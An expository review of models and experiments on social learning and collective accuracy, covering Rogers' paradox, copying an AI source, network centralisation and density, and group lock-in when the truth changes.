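A learner's expected payoff is $1+p-c=1.3$, however many copiers there are. A copier is right if the person they copy was right and the world has not changed, so a copier's payoff is $1+vr$, where $r$ is the share of the population that is right. If a share $k$ of the population copies, that share settles at

$$r=(1-k)\,p+k\,v\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{(1-k)\,p}{1-kv}$$

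| Copiers | Members who are right | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 50% | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 56% | 44% | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| 83% | 33% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 17% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.16 |

The first copiers do better than the learners, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date, and their advantage shrinks until it disappears when 83 per cent of the population copies. The average payoff is then 1.3, the same as before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox. Copying reduces the effort spent on learning, but the loss of accuracy cancels that benefit, and the share of members who are right falls from a half to a third.

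The population could have kept part of the gain from copying, since the average payoff peaks at 1.36 when 56 per cent copy. But at that point a copier's payoff is still 0.1 higher than a learner's, so more members switch to copying. At equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, and because a learner's payoff never changes in the model, the gain disappears.

### Ways out of the paradox

Members who can combine the two ways of learning do much better. In 2007, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed "critical" learners, who copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. When the tutorial adds them to the simulation, they almost completely replace the other two types. According to its equations, if everyone is a critical learner, 91 per cent are right, only 18 per cent have to learn for themselves in any generation, and the average payoff is 1.87. Boyd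 and Richerson had earlier proposed the reverse order, "selective" learning, in which people try for themselves and copy only if the result is inconclusive.

Critical learning requires a member to recognise a wrong answer in time to replace it. Members can do this with a leaking canoe but not with a forecast. De Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, therefore look for another solution to the paradox. They also consider a harder version, in which copying spreads even if learning is free. Followers in their model ask several others and adopt the majority view, so at first they are more accurate than the informed members, who judge alone. Following then spreads until nearly everyone is copying other followers and the advantage is gone.

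Their solution also rewards informed members for having an audience. A member's success depends on accuracy, with a penalty for seeking information and a bonus for each listener. Some followers also prefer sources whose forecasts differ from the average of those they hear. Without this preference, followers drop the informed members, even when those members are more accurate. This happens because followers mostly make the same forecast and share the same errors, so an informed member who is sometimes wrong alone ends up with the worst recent record.

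With a moderate bonus for being heard, three types coexist in the simulations: informed members, followers who seek out original views, and followers who don't. The followers are then more accurate than the informed members, whose bonus makes up for their lower accuracy. If the bonus is too small, the informed members die out and accuracy falls to that of a coin toss. If the bonus is too large, the followers who seek original views die out because their unusual forecasts lose them listeners. The informed members then lose their audience and die out too.

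The arrangement is also open to fraud. A member can appear original without becoming informed by adopting whatever view is in the minority. When informed members were right only 52 per cent of the time, such impostors spread and destroyed the benefit. On easier questions, their poor records exposed them. De Courson and colleagues conclude that the division of labour is more likely to hold in a field like weather forecasting than in finance. They know of no experiment that has tested the central assumption, a taste for originality.

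Informed members can also earn more by acting first. Suppose a correct forecast is worth $\beta>1$ times as much to someone who trades on it before the followers do. Informed members can then survive with lower accuracy than the followers, as long as the extra profit, $(\beta-1)p$, exceeds the cost of information.

### Finding the way together

Individuals can contribute to a group by working to become more competent or by attending to their own evidence. In *Accuracy, rationality and specialization in a generalized model of collective navigation*, Mann, Bailey and Codling (2024) model animals heading for a distant target. At every step, each member receives a new private signal with a standard deviation of 1 and sees the others' current headings with some error. It sets its next heading by giving weight $w$ to the new signal and $1-w$ to the group's average heading. That average includes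 the member's own heading, so the social weight is slightly below $1-w$.

The best $w$ is small, because the headings already contain information from many earlier signals. For ten members who see each other's headings with an error of 0.2, the model's equations give these values:

| Who chooses the weight | Weight on own signal | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The group, to minimise everyone's error | 0.041 | 0.107 |
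| One member alone, while the others keep 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.103 for that member |
| Every member, each minimising their own error | 0.016 | 0.128 |

At the weighting that is best for the group, any one member can become more accurate by putting less weight on its own signal about the target and more on the other members. When all of them do this, less new information enters the group, and everyone's error rises by about 20 per cent. This is free-riding even though information is free, since a member that uses its own signal gives up only a little of its own accuracy. The loss is small in absolute terms here, because both errors are about a tenth of the error a member would have if it relied only on its newest signal.

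The conflict is sharper when one of the ten is an expert. The group does best if the expert attends much more to its own signal than it would choose to, so that the others can benefit. The expert then has a larger error than the nine naive members. If all members choose for themselves, the expert is the most accurate. But when the naive members' signals are very poor, even the expert does worse than under the group's best weighting. All members, including the expert, still follow the naive ones to some extent, because the naive members' headings store information from the past.

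Mann and colleagues then make information costly and let members adjust, in small random steps, the precision of their own signal, how precisely they see the others, and the weight they give to each. A signal with standard deviation $\epsilon$ costs $1/\epsilon^k$, and the cost of seeing others takes the same form. With $k=1$, halving the error doubles the cost. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 734 split into a leader, who acquired a good signal and ignored the partner, and a follower, who relied on the partner instead of acquiring a good signal. In the other 266, both members relied on their own signals. In groups of five and ten, a single leader always emerged when $k$ was small.

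Above a $k$ of about 1.5, where the cost of very precise information rises disproportionately, all members settled on the same strategy. The exact threshold has no special significance, because Mann and colleagues chose the cost function arbitrarily. They attribute the single leader to the assumption that everyone can see everyone else, because models in which members see only those nearby usually produce several leaders.

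Zafeiris and Vicsek also compared individual and group optimisation in their flocking task, with groups of 20, 50 and 100. When the algorithm optimised each member's own result, defined as speed of arrival minus a penalty for that member's competence, the flock divided into members with fairly high competence and members with almost none. When it optimised the group's result, intermediate levels of competence appeared too, and the difference between the two cases grew with the size of the flock. But the group's score, unlike the individual score, also rewarded staying together and not losing anyone, and some of the difference may come from that. Zafeiris and Vicsek expect real groups, in which both pressures probably act, to fall in between.

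### A free source that everyone can copy

An AI system that has learned from what people write can make copying take even less effort. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) add such a system to Rogers' model in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. They simulate 1,000 people in a world that has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. People can learn for themselves, with a success rate of about 63 per cent after subtracting the penalty for learning, copy one another, or copy the AI system without penalty. After each step, the system updates to match the population's average knowledge. People who are right are more likely to survive, and newcomers inherit the survivors' ways of learning.

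In the long run, the population's understanding of the world scores 0.58, the same as when everyone learns alone. Making the AI system easier or more reliable to copy than other people doesn't change this score. Withdrawing the system whenever people would do better learning for themselves doesn't change it either, though people then rely on the system much less.

As in the original model, critical use helps. If people check the system's answer and learn for themselves when it is wrong, the measure rises to 0.89, though the gain is smaller when the world changes quickly. People in the simulation always recognise a wrong answer, but Collins and colleagues cite research in which users often accept wrong answers.

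Some AI systems make discoveries of their own as well as averaging what people know, so Collins and colleagues also simulate one that can learn directly from the world. If it does this without penalty and always succeeds, the measure reaches 0.93 even without critical use. If it succeeds less often than people do, those who use it uncritically gain nothing from its learning. A system that learns badly without penalty can harm critical users, because it replaces good second-hand knowledge with its own mistakes. In the worst case, the measure falls from 0.89 back to 0.58.

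Effortless copying may also erode the competence it depends on. In a further simulation, each use of the AI system cuts a person's chance of learning successfully by a tenth, so the chance more than halves after seven uses. The population then understands the world less well than it would with critical learning alone. If people can also copy one another, which takes more effort, they gradually move away from the AI system and their understanding stays high. People in the model can't choose to protect their skills in advance; the shift happens because those who keep their ability to learn survive more often.

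*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends the simulation to several AI systems. When the simulation matches each learner to the source that suits them, the population does better than if everyone learned alone.

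## Which networks help and which spread error

Once everyone has finished learning, the accuracy of the group's answer still depends on who can see whom. Suppose ten members make independent, unbiased errors, each with a variance of 100, and keep averaging with their neighbours until they agree. The variance of their consensus is 100 times the sum of their squared shares of the long-run influence. If all ten have equal influence, the sum is 0.1 and the variance is 10, the same as for an average of ten independent estimates. If one member, the hub, holds half the influence and the other nine share the rest equally, the sum is

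$$0.5^2+9\left(\frac{0.5}{9}\right)^2=0.278$$

The variance is now 27.8, so the ten members' estimates are equivalent to only about 3.6 independent ones. Adding members hardly helps, because a hundred members with such a hub are equivalent to 3.96 independent estimates, and no group of this kind, however large, is equivalent to more than four.

Hubs like this arise easily. In a star network, one central member sees everyone, and the others see only that member. If all members use the same social weight in the DeGroot model, the central member has exactly half the influence, however large the group.

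The other members still gain from listening to the hub, since each one's error variance falls from 100 alone to 27.8 after the group agrees. But averaging the first estimates would have lowered it to 10.

Pilgrim and Becker give a formula for how far a network moves the group's mean:

$$\frac{\text{change in the group's mean}}{\text{standard deviation of the first estimates}}=c_v\,r$$

Centralisation, $c_v$, is the standard deviation of the members' influence divided by its mean, and $r$ is the correlation between influence and first estimate. In the ten-person example, $c_v$ is 1.33 and the group's mean moves 44 per cent of the way towards the hub's estimate.

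Whether this move helps depends on which side of the mean the hub's estimate falls and how far away it is. Suppose the truth is 100 and the mean of the first estimates is 90. A hub who says 70 lowers the group's answer to 81. A hub who says 120 raises it to 103, which is closer to the truth than 90 was, even though the hub's error was twice the group's. A hub who says 150 raises it to 117, which is further from the truth than 90 was.

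### Stars and evenly connected groups in the laboratory

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online to test the effect of a hub. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. More accurate answers earned more money. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise.

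Each of the 13 trials had two networks of 40 people. In the decentralised network, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralised network, one randomly chosen participant was connected to everyone else, and the others were connected only to that person. Before each revision, participants saw the average answer of their neighbours, but they knew nothing about the network. Another eight groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

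The table gives average errors in standard deviations of the first answers.

| Condition | Measure | First answers | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Individual error | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| No contact | Error of the group's mean | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbours each | Individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Four neighbours each | Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, hub on the truth's side of the mean | Error of the group's mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
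| Star, hub on the other side | Error of the group's mean | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the decentralised networks, the group's mean improved in 12 of the 13 trials. Equal influence alone would have left the mean unchanged. It improved because more accurate people changed their answers less, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours' average. Becker and colleagues estimate that someone with a perfect first answer gave neighbours a weight of about 0.26, and that this weight rose by 0.05 for every standard deviation of error. People who give their neighbours less weight have more long-run influence, so someone with a perfect first answer has about 1.4 times the influence of someone who is two standard deviations off.

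In the stars, the mean didn't reliably become more or less accurate. It followed the hub, who was on the helpful side in 30 of the 57 estimates and on the wrong side in 27. If everyone had used the typical social weights in the experiment, about 0.37 at the first revision and 0.26 at the second, the hub would have had 44 per cent of the influence on the final mean. The hubs' own average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78, because they saw the average of 39 other people.

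Choosing a better hub would have been hard in this experiment because a participant's accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted their accuracy on another. The average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03 in the two sets of questions. This is a feature of guessing games, and in work where skill carries over from one question to the next, a group has a better chance of putting a good judge at the centre.

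Both networks reduced diversity by about the same amount, 43 per cent in the decentralised groups and 42 per cent in the stars, so the loss of diversity can't explain why only one of them improved the group's answer. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), with groups of twelve, found that seeing others' estimates reduced diversity without improving accuracy. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2017 study, argues that the earlier experiment was too small to detect the improvement.

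### When most people guess low and a few guess very high

When people guess a large quantity, usually most of the guesses are low and a few are enormous, because a guess can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. The enormous guesses raise the mean above what most people guessed.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this can make a hub useful. In their model the group's answer is

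$$\omega\times(\text{hub's estimate})+(1-\omega)\times(\text{mean of all estimates})$$

where $\omega$ runs from 0, for equal influence, to 1, for a hub who decides alone. The hub is a random member. The researchers calculate how often this answer is closer to the truth than the plain mean.

Suppose ten people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 1,000. Nine say 800 and one says 4,800, so the mean is 1,200. Now suppose one person, the hub, has half the influence, as before. If the hub is one of the nine, the group's answer is 1,022. If the hub is the person who said 4,800, the answer is 2,800. A randomly chosen hub therefore improves the answer nine times out of ten.

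But the average squared error rises from 40,000 to about 324,000, because the error in the one bad case is so large. The average squared error rises for any distribution with a finite variance, because a random hub has the same expected estimate as everybody else, so giving that person extra influence leaves the group's bias unchanged and increases its variance. Centralisation can produce the closer estimate more often in this model, but it can't lower the average squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues note that the comparison can change with the measure of error. Their measure suits a contest in which only being closer counts, but it is a poor guide when a huge mistake is much worse than a small one.

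One model uses a group of 50, $\omega=1/3$ and log-normal estimates, which have a long right tail. In this model, centralisation tends to be more accurate when people overestimate or their guesses vary widely. Equal influence tends to be more accurate when people underestimate and agree fairly closely, because the mean is already too low and a typical hub's estimate is lower still.

Almaatouq and colleagues then reanalysed four experiments, including the one by Becker and colleagues, which together covered 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. For each task they compared how well a log-normal curve and a bell curve fitted the first estimates. Groups that exchanged estimates ended up more accurate than groups that didn't when the log-normal curve fitted better, and less accurate when the bell curve did.

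This reanalysis tests centralisation only indirectly. The researchers counted every group that interacted as centralised, because some people are always more talkative, persuasive or stubborn than others, and counted groups without contact as decentralised. Becker's evenly connected networks therefore count as centralised. The result could also arise without any hub. If people with wild guesses revise their answers more than others do after seeing their neighbours' answers, the mean will improve on exactly the tasks with a long tail.

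A group can use the finding without knowing the correct answer, since the shape of the distribution depends only on its first estimates. Similar tasks also tend to produce similar shapes, so a group that regularly does the same kind of task can use past estimates as a guide.

### Experts with unequal audiences

A hub, meaning a person many others follow, can make a vote less accurate even if everyone is honest. *Swing voters curse in social networks* (2016) studies groups in which imperfect experts recommend a vote to uninformed people. Suppose there are three independent experts, each right 70 per cent of the time, and three uninformed voters. If the uninformed voters abstain, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy is the same if each expert has one follower, because each expert then controls two votes. But if all three uninformed voters follow the same expert, that expert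 controls four of the six votes, and accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

*Swing voters curse in social networks* shows that following the expert can be an equilibrium in some unbalanced networks, even though the group would decide better if nobody talked before the vote. In that equilibrium, no listener has a reason to change their behaviour individually.

Centralised networks did better in an experiment in which the early evidence was misleading. In *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems*, 1,620 people, each in a network with one of seven levels of centralisation, tried to solve a murder mystery in which early clues pointed to the wrong answer and later ones to the right one. People at the edge of a centralised network worked relatively independently, so they were less likely to get stuck on the early answer. This advantage comes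 from having few neighbours, since most people in a star network see only the person at the hub.

### How many neighbours are too many

When people repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours', the number of neighbours hardly matters. If everyone has the same number, having more makes the group converge faster but doesn't change the consensus. Becker and colleagues simulated groups of 40 and found that density, the share of possible links that exist, had negligible effects. But density can matter a great deal when people answer in turn and don't recognise that earlier answers repeat one another.

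*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) models such a queue. Each member gets a private piece of evidence about which of two states of the world is true, and announces a probability. Independent pieces of evidence add up when measured in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two states' probabilities. The members' one mistake is to treat every answer they see as if it rested only on that person's own evidence.

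When members answer in turn and each adds all earlier answers to their own evidence $e_i$, the first announces $e_1$, the second $e_1+e_2$, the third $2e_1+e_2+e_3$ and the fourth $4e_1+2e_2+e_3+e_4$. In a long queue, the first member has half of the influence, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The squares of these shares add up to one third, so even an endless queue is only as accurate as three independent members.

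If members instead give each earlier answer a weight of $q$, which represents the network's density, late members are as accurate as $(2+q)/q$ independent members pooling their evidence. That is 9 members when $q$ is 0.25 and 3.7 when it is 0.75. If the evidence is normally distributed and would lead a single member to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, late members are right about 94 per cent of the time in the sparse network and 84 per cent in the dense one.

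Dasaratha and He tested the prediction in an experiment where groups of 40 people guessed in turn between two states, after each received a private signal and saw some of the earlier guesses. Participants saw each earlier guess with a probability of 25 per cent in the sparse networks and 75 per cent in the dense ones. There were 130 networks of each kind. The researchers chose the accuracy of the last eight people as their measure before collecting data. Compared with people who saw no other guesses, those eight were right 12.6 per cent more often in the sparse networks and 5.7 per cent more often in the dense ones ($p=0.024$). The difference would have been smaller if participants had been fully rational.

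However, density had no significant effect on average across all 40 people. Early members did better in the dense networks because they had more guesses to learn from and little repetition had built up yet. A sparse network therefore suits a long sequence of people in which the later answers matter most.

In the same model, a group split into two loosely connected halves is less likely to agree on the wrong answer than a well-mixed one, because its members take longer to converge and more independent evidence gets into the consensus. But when members announce only a choice and not a probability, the halves can disagree forever, leaving one of them permanently wrong, even if members see an unlimited number of people from the other half.

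Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, also found that more contacts make a group less competent. They simulated a wide range of networks whose members start out undecided, consult outside sources and talk to one another. Average degree (the mean number of contacts per member) and clustering (how often a member's neighbours are also each other's neighbours) accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in collective competence between networks. Increasing either one lowered competence and made the network more likely to lock into a false opinion.

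Clustering has a different effect from splitting a group in two. A member of a tight cluster is likely to hear the same information from several people. Suppose a source who is right 70 per cent of the time tells two neighbours, and both pass the answer on to a third. If the third treats them as independent sources, the answer will seem 84 per cent certain. A divided group may contain many such clusters, so its members can be overconfident even though the division keeps their mistake from spreading to everyone.

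### People who are used to a smaller network

How much weight to give a neighbour's choice depends on how many others that neighbour could see. If five independent choices are each right 70 per cent of the time, they are right 98.6 per cent of the time when they all agree. In the cascade model, where each member sees all earlier choices, the same run of five matching choices is right only 75.3 per cent of the time.

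Mann (2021), in *Collective decision-making under changing social environments among agents adapted to sparse connectivity*, derives the best rule for members of a group of ten who choose in turn and see on average 90, 50 or 10 per cent of the earlier choices. The fewer choices members can see, the more strongly they should follow them. When they see very few, they can ignore the order of the choices and use only the difference in how many members chose each option.

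Mann then puts members adapted to sparse contact into a group where everyone can see everyone, without letting them change their rule. Under normal conditions, groups with few contacts are much less likely to reach a consensus than groups with many. After the change the pattern reverses, and members used to the fewest contacts agree the most. They still weight each choice as if it were mostly independent, although the choices now largely repeat one another.

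In groups of 101, the best rule was almost identical for members with an average of one, five or ten neighbours. Members with more neighbours behaved more socially only because they saw more choices. An observer unaware of the network would wrongly conclude that these members were more inclined to copy. Mann suggests that animals moved to a laboratory and people who join highly connected online communities may face such a change in their number of neighbours. The simulations don't show how quickly real people adjust.

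### Networks that differ only in shape

Pérez, Zamora and Eguíluz (2016), in *Collective Intelligence*, compared a regular lattice, in which everyone's links follow the same pattern, with a random network. In both, every player had four neighbours. Groups of 20 and 17 players each played four games against one another, with 225 seconds to complete a ten-position code using three possible colours. Each player first saw three of the positions and could then see the neighbours' proposals. A player who kept the three known positions and guessed the rest would get 5.3 right on average. Players finished with an average of 8.3 in both networks, and the researchers found no significant difference between the networks at any stage.

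The experiment couldn't have revealed much difference between the networks, because both had the same number of links per player and no hub, and no player was more than two steps from someone who had seen any given position. But within the games, players one step from such a person were about 24 per cent more likely to get the position right than players two steps away, so a lattice with hundreds of players might be slower than a random network of the same size. The result resembles that of Zafeiris and Vicsek, who found similar optima across their four networks, though their groups could adjust competence and social weight to each network.

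### When sharing information costs something

In the cases so far, members always let their neighbours see what they think. If telling others takes effort or helps a rival, members may keep quiet, and the network affects how many of them do. *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026) models a group whose members estimate the mix of colours in a box. Each member draws a few balls and either shares the result with all neighbours, taking a penalty for each one, or keeps it private. Members who keep quiet still receive what their neighbours share.

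A member's payoff is a reward for accuracy minus the cost of sharing. After each round, one randomly chosen member copies a neighbour's strategy, and is more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Members also switch strategy at random, but so rarely that the group spends almost all its time with either everyone sharing or nobody sharing.

If a box holds balls of two colours in equal numbers and everyone draws one, a member's expected squared error is 0.5 without sharing. When everyone shares with $k$ neighbours, each member can use $k+1$ balls, and the error falls to $0.5/(k+1)$. More neighbours therefore always reduce the error as long as everyone shares. But members give up more when they share with more neighbours, so sharing is less likely to survive.

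Wang and colleagues compared all 21 connected networks of five members. The complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone, had the lowest error when everyone shared (0.1), but its members shared least often. Sharing was most common in a line, where the error with full sharing is 0.2. The ring was in between on both counts, with an error of 0.167, and performed best overall. Sharing lowers the error by 0.4 in the complete network and by 0.333 in the ring, so the ring does better if its members share more than 1.2 times as often as those in the complete network.

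For very large random networks in which everyone has the same degree, Wang and colleagues derive the best number of neighbours:

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{R\,s}{G\,c}+1}-1$$

$R$ sets the size of the reward, $s$ is the number of balls each member draws, $c$ is the cost of sharing with one neighbour, and $G$ is the probability that two randomly drawn balls differ in colour. The true optimum is one of the two whole numbers on either side of $k^*$, and is at least 2. In the example with one ball, two equally common colours and a cost of 1, the optimum is three neighbours when the reward is 7.5 and six when it is 24. A more varied mix of colours lowers the optimum.

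The best number of neighbours also depends on group size. With 50 members and a reward of 3, it was about four, and it was also close to four in three other kinds of network. In a very large group, the formula gives 1.65 for the same reward, so two neighbours would be best.

In groups of 100 with 400 draws to divide, performance was highest for some sizes of reward when members with more neighbours got fewer draws. The reason is the assumption that sharing more draws costs more, which gives a hub with many draws and many neighbours the strongest reason to keep its draws private.

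These results concern individual accuracy. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and the same number of draws, sharing doesn't change the mean of the group's estimates, because each ball counts equally whether or not members share it. A committee that needed only one average would gain nothing from such a network. In the model, information also travels only one step, so nobody counts the same ball twice. In a group whose members pass on what they hear, having many neighbours would also have the drawback that Dasaratha and He describe.

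### Why the findings differ

| Study | Task | Accuracy measure | Do members adapt the weight they give others? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Estimating quantities in pictures | Error of the group's mean and of individuals | Yes, accurate people move less | Even networks help, and stars follow the hub |
| Almaatouq and colleagues | Numerical estimates from four experiments | Whether the group's mean gets closer, and its error | Not in the model, but participants could | The shape of the first estimates decides |
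| *Swing voters curse in social networks* | Voting after expert advice | Accuracy of the vote | They may follow their expert in equilibrium | An expert with too large an audience does harm |
| Hahn and colleagues | Finding the true opinion by discussion | Collective competence | The model includes trust between members | High degree and clustering do harm |
| Dasaratha and He | Choosing between two states in turn | Share of the last eight people who are right | Not enough to allow for repetition | Sparse networks are better for late members |
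| Mann | Choosing between two options in turn | Agreement and quality of decisions | Only to the network they are used to | A sudden rise in contacts increases consensus |
| Pérez and colleagues | Completing a colour code | Correct positions per player | Players decide for themselves | Lattice and random network are equal |
| Wang and colleagues | Estimating a mix of colours | Average individual error | No, they choose only whether to share | An intermediate number of neighbours is best |

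Becker's simulations and Dasaratha and He's model give different results for network density because they differ in whose estimates get repeated. In Becker's simulations, everyone revises at the same time and has the same number of neighbours, so members hear every first estimate repeatedly but equally often, and no one gains influence. In Dasaratha and He's model, people answer in a queue and only the early answers are repeated, which gives the people who answer first more influence.

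The same network can improve accuracy by one measure and reduce it by another. In the ten-person group with a hub, for example, members become more accurate while the group's answer becomes less accurate.

Adaptation can change who has influence without changing any links. Becker's participants improved an evenly connected group by holding on to good answers, an effect that a model with fixed, equal weights would not capture. Mann's members also adapted, but to a network that no longer existed. Almaatouq and colleagues expect hubs to help or harm more consistently when accuracy and position are correlated. Becker and colleagues ruled out this correlation by choosing their hubs at random, but it can arise in groups whose members can switch neighbours.

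## What happens when the truth changes

Most of the groups described so far were looking for an answer that stayed the same while they talked. Prices, river levels and a predator's location all change, so a group tracking them has to drop old answers as well as find new ones. Averaging over many people and moments reduces noise, but some of the estimates in the average are out of date.

### Noise and delay

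Suppose the truth is either +1 or −1, and at every step each member receives a fresh private signal, which is the truth plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Each member has $k$ neighbours. A member's new estimate gives a total social weight of $s$ to the neighbours' average estimate from the step before and $1-s$ to the new signal. This is the DeGroot model with a steady supply of evidence. If neighbours' errors are independent, as they nearly are in a large network with few links per member, a member's error variance settles at

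$$V=\frac{(1-s)^2}{1-s^2/k}\,\sigma^2$$

The group's mean estimate moves a fraction $1-s$ of the remaining distance to the truth at each step. If the mean is +1 when the truth flips to −1, the mean is $-1+2s^n$ after $n$ steps.

With eight neighbours and a social weight of 0.5, the error variance is 26% of a lone member's. After the truth flips, the mean estimate falls to 0 at the first step and turns negative at the second, reaching −0.5. Raising the weight to 0.9 cuts the variance to 1.1% of a lone member's, but the mean estimate does not turn negative until the seventh step.

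The last two columns of the table assume that $\sigma^2$ is 5 and that members answer with the sign of their estimate.

| Total social weight | Error variance (lone member = 1) | Steps until the mean changes sign | Members right if the truth flips every 250 steps | Members right if it flips every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 7 | 97% | 65% |
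| 0.97 | 0.001 | 23 | 91% | 58% |

A social weight of 0.9 works very well when the truth rarely changes, but it does slightly worse than ignoring neighbours when the truth changes every ten steps.

Engineers who design learning rules for networks face the same choice. Bordignon and Matta (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, note that standard rules keep improving while the truth stays the same but respond slowly when it changes. They add a step size that controls how strongly members adapt to new data. The probability of error falls exponentially with the inverse of the step size, so a smaller step size makes errors less likely but slows the response to change. *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off in simulations.

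### Four ways of passing messages

In the example, members see their neighbours' exact estimates. Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026), in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, ask what happens when they see less than that. In their model, member $i$'s estimate at time $t$ is

$$e_{i,t}=\frac{o_{i,t}+\omega\sum_j m_{j,t-1}}{1+k_i\,\omega}$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is the member's private observation, $m_{j,t-1}$ is the message from neighbour $j$ at the previous step, and $k_i$ is the number of neighbours. The authors call $\omega$ the social weight, but it is a ratio for each neighbour: at $\omega=0.5$, one neighbour's message counts half as much as the member's own observation. The total share that comes from neighbours is

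$$s=\frac{k\,\omega}{1+k\,\omega}$$

For a member with eight neighbours, the total social weight is 0.5 when $\omega$ is 0.125, 0.9 when $\omega$ is 1.125 and 0.97 when $\omega$ is 4. For the same $\omega$, members with more neighbours have a higher total social weight.

The model has four versions, which differ in the messages members use:

- Members pass on their latest private observation.
- Members pass on their current estimate, as in the DeGroot model.
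- Members pass on a rounded estimate, which in the simplest case is just their choice of +1 or −1.
- Members pass on their full estimate, but each member attends only to the few messages with the largest absolute values.

Kong and colleagues simulated 512 members in a random network with eight neighbours each on average. The truth flipped every 250 steps, and private observations had a standard deviation of 2.24, the noise level in the table. Members acted on the sign of their estimate. Their errors tended to persist from one step to the next, which lowers accuracy slightly compared with independent errors.

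In all four versions, accuracy rose and then fell as the social weight increased from zero. The researchers distinguish mistakes caused by noisy observations, which become rarer as the weight grows, from mistakes caused by reacting to the change late or not at all, which become more common.

Accuracy fell gradually after the peak when members passed on observations or full estimates. Members who receive observations can't fall far behind the truth, because every message is only one step old. When members passed on choices, or attended only to the strongest messages, accuracy dropped suddenly at a critical weight and ended below that of members who ignored one another. At this noise level, a lone member is right about 67 per cent of the time, while a group that has stopped reacting is right only half of the time, when the truth happens to match its answer.

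### How a group locks in

Suppose members see only choices, each has eight neighbours, and everyone has settled on +1 when the truth flips to −1. A member whose neighbours all say +1 will switch only if their own observation is below $-8\omega$. At a total social weight of 0.5, this threshold is −1, and half of the members see something lower straight away. At 0.9, the threshold is −9, and only about one observation in 6,000 is that low. A member who does switch will probably switch back at the next step, because all eight neighbours still say +1.

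If members shared their full estimates with the same weight of 0.9, the mean estimate would drop from 1 to 0.8 at the first step, and the neighbours would pass the drop on. Sharing only a choice doesn't pass on this drop, because the choice is +1 at both estimates.

Kong and colleagues track the mean and the spread of the estimates from step to step. At a low social weight, the mean has one stable state, on the same side as the truth, and the group reaches it from any starting point. Above a critical weight, a second stable state appears near the wrong answer. With exactly eight neighbours each and independent errors, the critical weight in their equations is about 0.84. At a weight of 0.80, the group's mean changes sign six steps after the truth flips, and at 0.83 it takes 14 steps. At 0.85 it never changes sign, and about 97 per cent of members keep giving the old answer. With full estimates,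 the change would take four or five steps at all three weights.

The group's answer now depends on its past answer as well as on the evidence, which physicists call hysteresis. To measure this, the researchers moved the truth gradually from a high value to a low one and back. At high social weights, the group kept its old answer until the truth had gone well beyond −1 or +1. A flip between −1 and +1 is then too small to change the group's answer, however often it happens. During this lock-in, members keep confirming the answer to one another even though they receive evidence against it at every step.

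Yang and colleagues found a similar second state among social learners who exaggerate the majority. In this model, reducing an estimate to a choice has the same effect, although nobody exaggerates on purpose. If all the estimates are slightly above zero, every choice is +1. The hysteresis is smaller when members can also answer 0, or have five answers to choose from, because they can then see some of their neighbours' doubt.

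Limited attention causes lock-in differently. Suppose a member's eight neighbours have estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. Their average is 0.39, but if the member listens only to the two strongest, the average is 0.85. Neighbours who are changing their minds pass through values near zero, so the member ignores them just when they have something new to report. This lock-in appeared only when private observations were noisy enough, because members with nearly identical estimates lose nothing by listening to only a few neighbours.

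Lock-in also occurred when everyone could see everyone, and in more detailed models of ants following scent trails and of neurons. The neurons locked in when they communicated by all-or-nothing spikes, but not when they passed on their voltage directly.

No fixed weight is safe at every noise level. In the version with choices, the weight that gave the highest accuracy when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.67 caused lock-in when it was 2.24. A group that tracks the truth very well can therefore stop tracking it altogether when the noise rises, even if its members behave the same way. Giving members a memory of their own previous estimate lowered peak accuracy, and in one version of memory tracking collapsed at a lower weight.

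### Members with few neighbours, and members who stop copying

A group that does react to a change relies on members with few neighbours. A member whose neighbours all give the old answer will switch only if its own observation favours the new answer by more than $k_i\omega$. If $\omega$ is 0.5 and the truth has just flipped to −1, half of all observations are strong enough to change the answer of a member with two neighbours, compared with 9 per cent for a member with eight and 0.1 per cent for a member with sixteen. In the simulations, members with few neighbours changed first, followed by those with more.

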